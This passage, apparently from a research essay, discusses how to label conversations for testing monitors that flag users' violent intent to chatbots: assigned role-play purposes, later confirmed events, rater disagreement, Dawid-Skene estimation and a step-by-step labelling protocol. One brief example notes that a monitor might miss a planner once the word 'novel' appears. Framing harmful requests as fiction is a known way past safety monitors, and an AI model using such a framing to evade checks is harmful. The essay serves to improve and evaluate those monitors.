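Researchers can know the intent behind a conversation if they assign it. They might ask some participants to plan an attack on an invented workplace and others to research a novel about such an attack, with both groups using the same chatbot. The raters and the monitor get the conversations but not the instructions. In AIMS, by contrast, the students had to infer the intent behind prompts, and nobody could check whether they were right.

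This method can separate raters' mistakes from the limits of the text. Suppose 100 participants play planners and 100 play novelists, and 30 conversations from each group are impossible to tell apart. Even a perfect reader would have to guess on those 60 and would get 170 of the 200 right on average. If experts get 140 right, better training might help with up to 30 more, but the remaining 30 would require information beyond the text.

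The main objection to role-play is that participants may not write like real planners. There is little evidence either way, but several differences seem likely. A role-player has no grievance, risks nothing by being frank, and may finish in an hour what a real user would spread over weeks. Participants may also imitate killers from films, whereas a real planner's questions could be dull and practical.

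A similar doubt applies when LLMs play users, because they may not express an assigned purpose clearly. This may have happened in the suicide-risk conversations that Bentley and colleagues tested.

The problem is smaller for harmless purposes because nobody has to act them out. A company could ask real crime writers, hunters and security researchers to donate conversations they have already had. These would give a fairly realistic measure of false alarms, although people may hold back their most embarrassing chats. The company could also check whether a classifier can easily distinguish the role-played planners' conversations from those in court records. If it can, high recall on the role-played set doesn't show that the monitor would find real planners.

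Until someone makes that comparison, assigned purposes are better for finding particular weaknesses than for estimating recall in ordinary use. For example, if a monitor misses a role-played planner as soon as the word "novel" appears, its developers should fix that fault even if the conversation is artificial.

### Later events

Sometimes evidence from outside the conversation shows what a user intended. The police may find a written plan or a recent weapon purchase, or the user may confess. A company can then label the user's earlier conversations as showing dangerous intent. The best evidence dates from the same days as the conversation. A dated plan from the week OpenAI's staff read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages would prove what the user intended at the time, but the attack eight months later does not.

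Using later violence to label intent has the same problems as using any outcome data: much violence goes unrecorded, some people who intend violence never commit it, and a referral may prevent the event that would have confirmed the intent. A company can avoid some of these problems by using violent events only to confirm intent, never to rule it out. A user with no known violence would then stay unlabelled rather than count as harmless.

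The company also has to consider how each case was discovered. If the police learned of a plot because the monitor flagged it, including that plot in a test of recall guarantees the monitor a success. Cases discovered another way, such as through a relative's call to the police, are much better for this test. Some government requests to OpenAI for users' conversations may also concern violence that its monitor never flagged. Whether a company may reuse such material for testing is a legal question.

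Confirmed cases will be few, so estimates based on them will be imprecise. If a monitor flagged 18 of 20 independently discovered planners, its estimated recall would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 97%. This is still evidence about real planners, which agreement between raters cannot provide.

### Keeping the spread of ratings

Most datasets reduce several ratings to a single label. Keeping every rating lets a company distinguish a conversation in which 3 of 10 raters see dangerous intent from one in which none do. AIMS loses some of this information because it merges its four-point scale into two labels, which removes the "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" ratings. When students disagreed, they had usually chosen neighbouring points on that scale.

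Keeping the spread of reviewers' labels is most useful for disclosure, where people can agree on the facts and still weigh the risks differently. It also protects minority judgments. Calderon and colleagues note that a single sensitive annotator, frequently from an underrepresented group, often recognises hate speech that the others miss. The same could happen with a threat in slang that only one reviewer understands.

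A majority can also hide the views of a whole group. Omar and colleagues tested LLMs on DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people from 13 demographic groups had rated for safety. Four LLMs passed against the pooled ratings of all annotators, but three of those failed against the ratings of Latinx annotators alone.

The objection is that a person's intent doesn't depend on what raters think. If 3 of 10 raters are worried about the warehouse novelist, that doesn't make the novelist 30% dangerous, and the company still has to decide what to do. The share is also imprecise, since 3 out of 10 is compatible with a share between 11% and 60% in a larger group of similar raters.

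Both points are correct, and they are reasons not to read the share of worried raters as a probability. The share is still worth keeping because a split shows which conversations need another look. If each conversation's author was assigned a purpose, a company could also measure how often the author was playing a planner when 3 in 10 raters were worried.

### Estimating accuracy and labels together

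Counting votes treats every rater as equally accurate. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed an alternative for a medical problem. Several doctors may record different answers when they take the same patient's history, and nobody has the true answer to compare them with. For dangerous intent, the method works like this:

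1. Start with a provisional label for each conversation, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat these labels as true, and calculate how often each rater recognises dangerous conversations and how often each raises a false alarm. Also calculate the share of dangerous conversations.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each conversation is dangerous.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

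A small example from Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, shows the effect on one item. Their example concerns labels in general, but the same numbers can describe three reviewers. Suppose the method has estimated that 20% of the conversations are dangerous and that the reviewers have these rates:

| Reviewer | Calls a dangerous conversation dangerous | Calls a harmless conversation dangerous |
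|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% |
| B | 65% | 30% |
| C | 90% | 20% |

A and B label a conversation dangerous, and C labels it harmless. The calculation multiplies the share of each kind of conversation by the chance that the reviewers would give these three labels:

If dangerous: 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

If harmless: 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the conversation is dangerous is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%. A majority vote would have labeled it dangerous, but the probability is low because A and B raise many false alarms and C rarely misses a real case.

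The pattern of agreement between reviewers makes it possible to estimate these rates without knowing the truth. With the rates in the table, A and C would agree on 59% of conversations, B and C on 62%, and A and B on only 55%. If errors are independent, C's higher agreement with both of the others suggests that C is the most accurate.

Labels from a reviewer who is consistently too strict are also useful, because the method corrects for the strictness. A reviewer who flags 10% of conversations regardless of content has no effect on the result.

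Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to the meanings of 45 words in context, with labels from up to 25 crowd workers per sentence. The probabilities were high for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the labels cost less than half as much as conventional ones. They conclude that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. Word meanings are easier to label than dangerous intent because a sentence usually contains enough information to determine what a word means.

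*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains the method's key assumption, that raters' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. If A and B had both learned to distrust fiction, their shared false alarms would look like evidence that they were accurate and C was not. Shared errors like these probably explain why the method did no better than a majority vote in Kohli's experiment.

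One partial remedy is to start from labels the company already trusts. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) did this with 400 human-labelled items when combining the labels of two LLMs. A safety team could start from conversations with assigned purposes or confirmed plots and keep those labels fixed while estimating the others.

### A labelling protocol

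The best source of labels depends on which of the four questions a company wants to answer:

| Question | Main source of labels | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Written definition applied by an LLM, with human rulings | People's labels made without the definition |
| Intent | Independent expert ratings with adjudication | Assigned purposes and confirmed plots |
| Likelihood | Later events across many similar users | Expert ratings of the same users |
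| Disclosure | Full spread of ratings, then a decision by a named person | Outside reviewers who don't know the company's decision |

This protocol is for intent, but most of it also works for the other questions. The word in brackets shows whether a step is based on published evidence or inferred from the arguments about labels.

1. Choose one question and write it at the top of the form (inference). GPT-5.4's labels changed a great deal when Berlin and Swanda changed the definition, so the wording clearly matters. But the benefit of separating these four questions remains untested.

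2. Sample unflagged conversations as well as flagged ones (evidence). Recall is impossible to estimate without them, as the arithmetic of missed cases shows. The results then need weighting to match real traffic, as in Berlin and Swanda's study. For a sample as large as theirs, 1,200 conversations per category, three raters who spent five minutes on each would need 300 hours. That is affordable for a large company, though still too small a sample to rule out many missed cases.

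3. Hide the monitor's verdict, and mix the flagged and unflagged conversations (evidence). Agarwaal and colleagues found that people marked far more faults in video ads when they could see a model's findings. The effect on judgments of intent could be larger or smaller.

4. Have at least three people rate each conversation independently (evidence). They should see the same material, write one sentence about the user's goal and be able to answer "cannot tell". In McNiel's study of psychiatric patients, predictions of violence were most accurate when physicians and nurses agreed. Three raters also allow a company to use the Dawid-Skene method and the tests for replacing an annotator.

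5. Report agreement before anyone discusses the cases (evidence). The report should include positive agreement, a chance-corrected coefficient and the share of conversations that each rater flagged. The simulations by Omar and colleagues show why this matters, since even random labels can pass as a replacement for people who hardly agree.

6. Adjudicate the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements (inference). The adjudicator should record whether each disagreement came from a mistake, a gap in the rule, missing context or a different threshold. MIT's pilot shows that the process is practical, but it had no independent answers with which to test whether the consensus labels were more accurate than the original ones.

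7. Have the same people rate some conversations again after several months (evidence). Repeated ratings in the study by Duits and Kempes suggested that assessors had stable but different ideas of what counts as planning an attack, which a single round could not have revealed. MIT's pilot repeated the ratings only for the models, and Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time on average.

8. Publish the uncertainty along with the labels (inference). Users of the dataset need the individual ratings, the adjudicated label, the reason for any change and the source of any outside evidence. They can then test a monitor once on the clear cases and again on everything, and see how much its score depends on the doubtful ones.

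The published intent entry for the warehouse novelist might contain Ines's "possible", Tom's "absent", a third rater's "cannot tell" and an adjudicated "cannot tell", with no outside evidence. A monitor would not be penalized for giving this conversation a middling score, but a score of 0 or 100 would imply knowledge that three careful readers could not find in the text.
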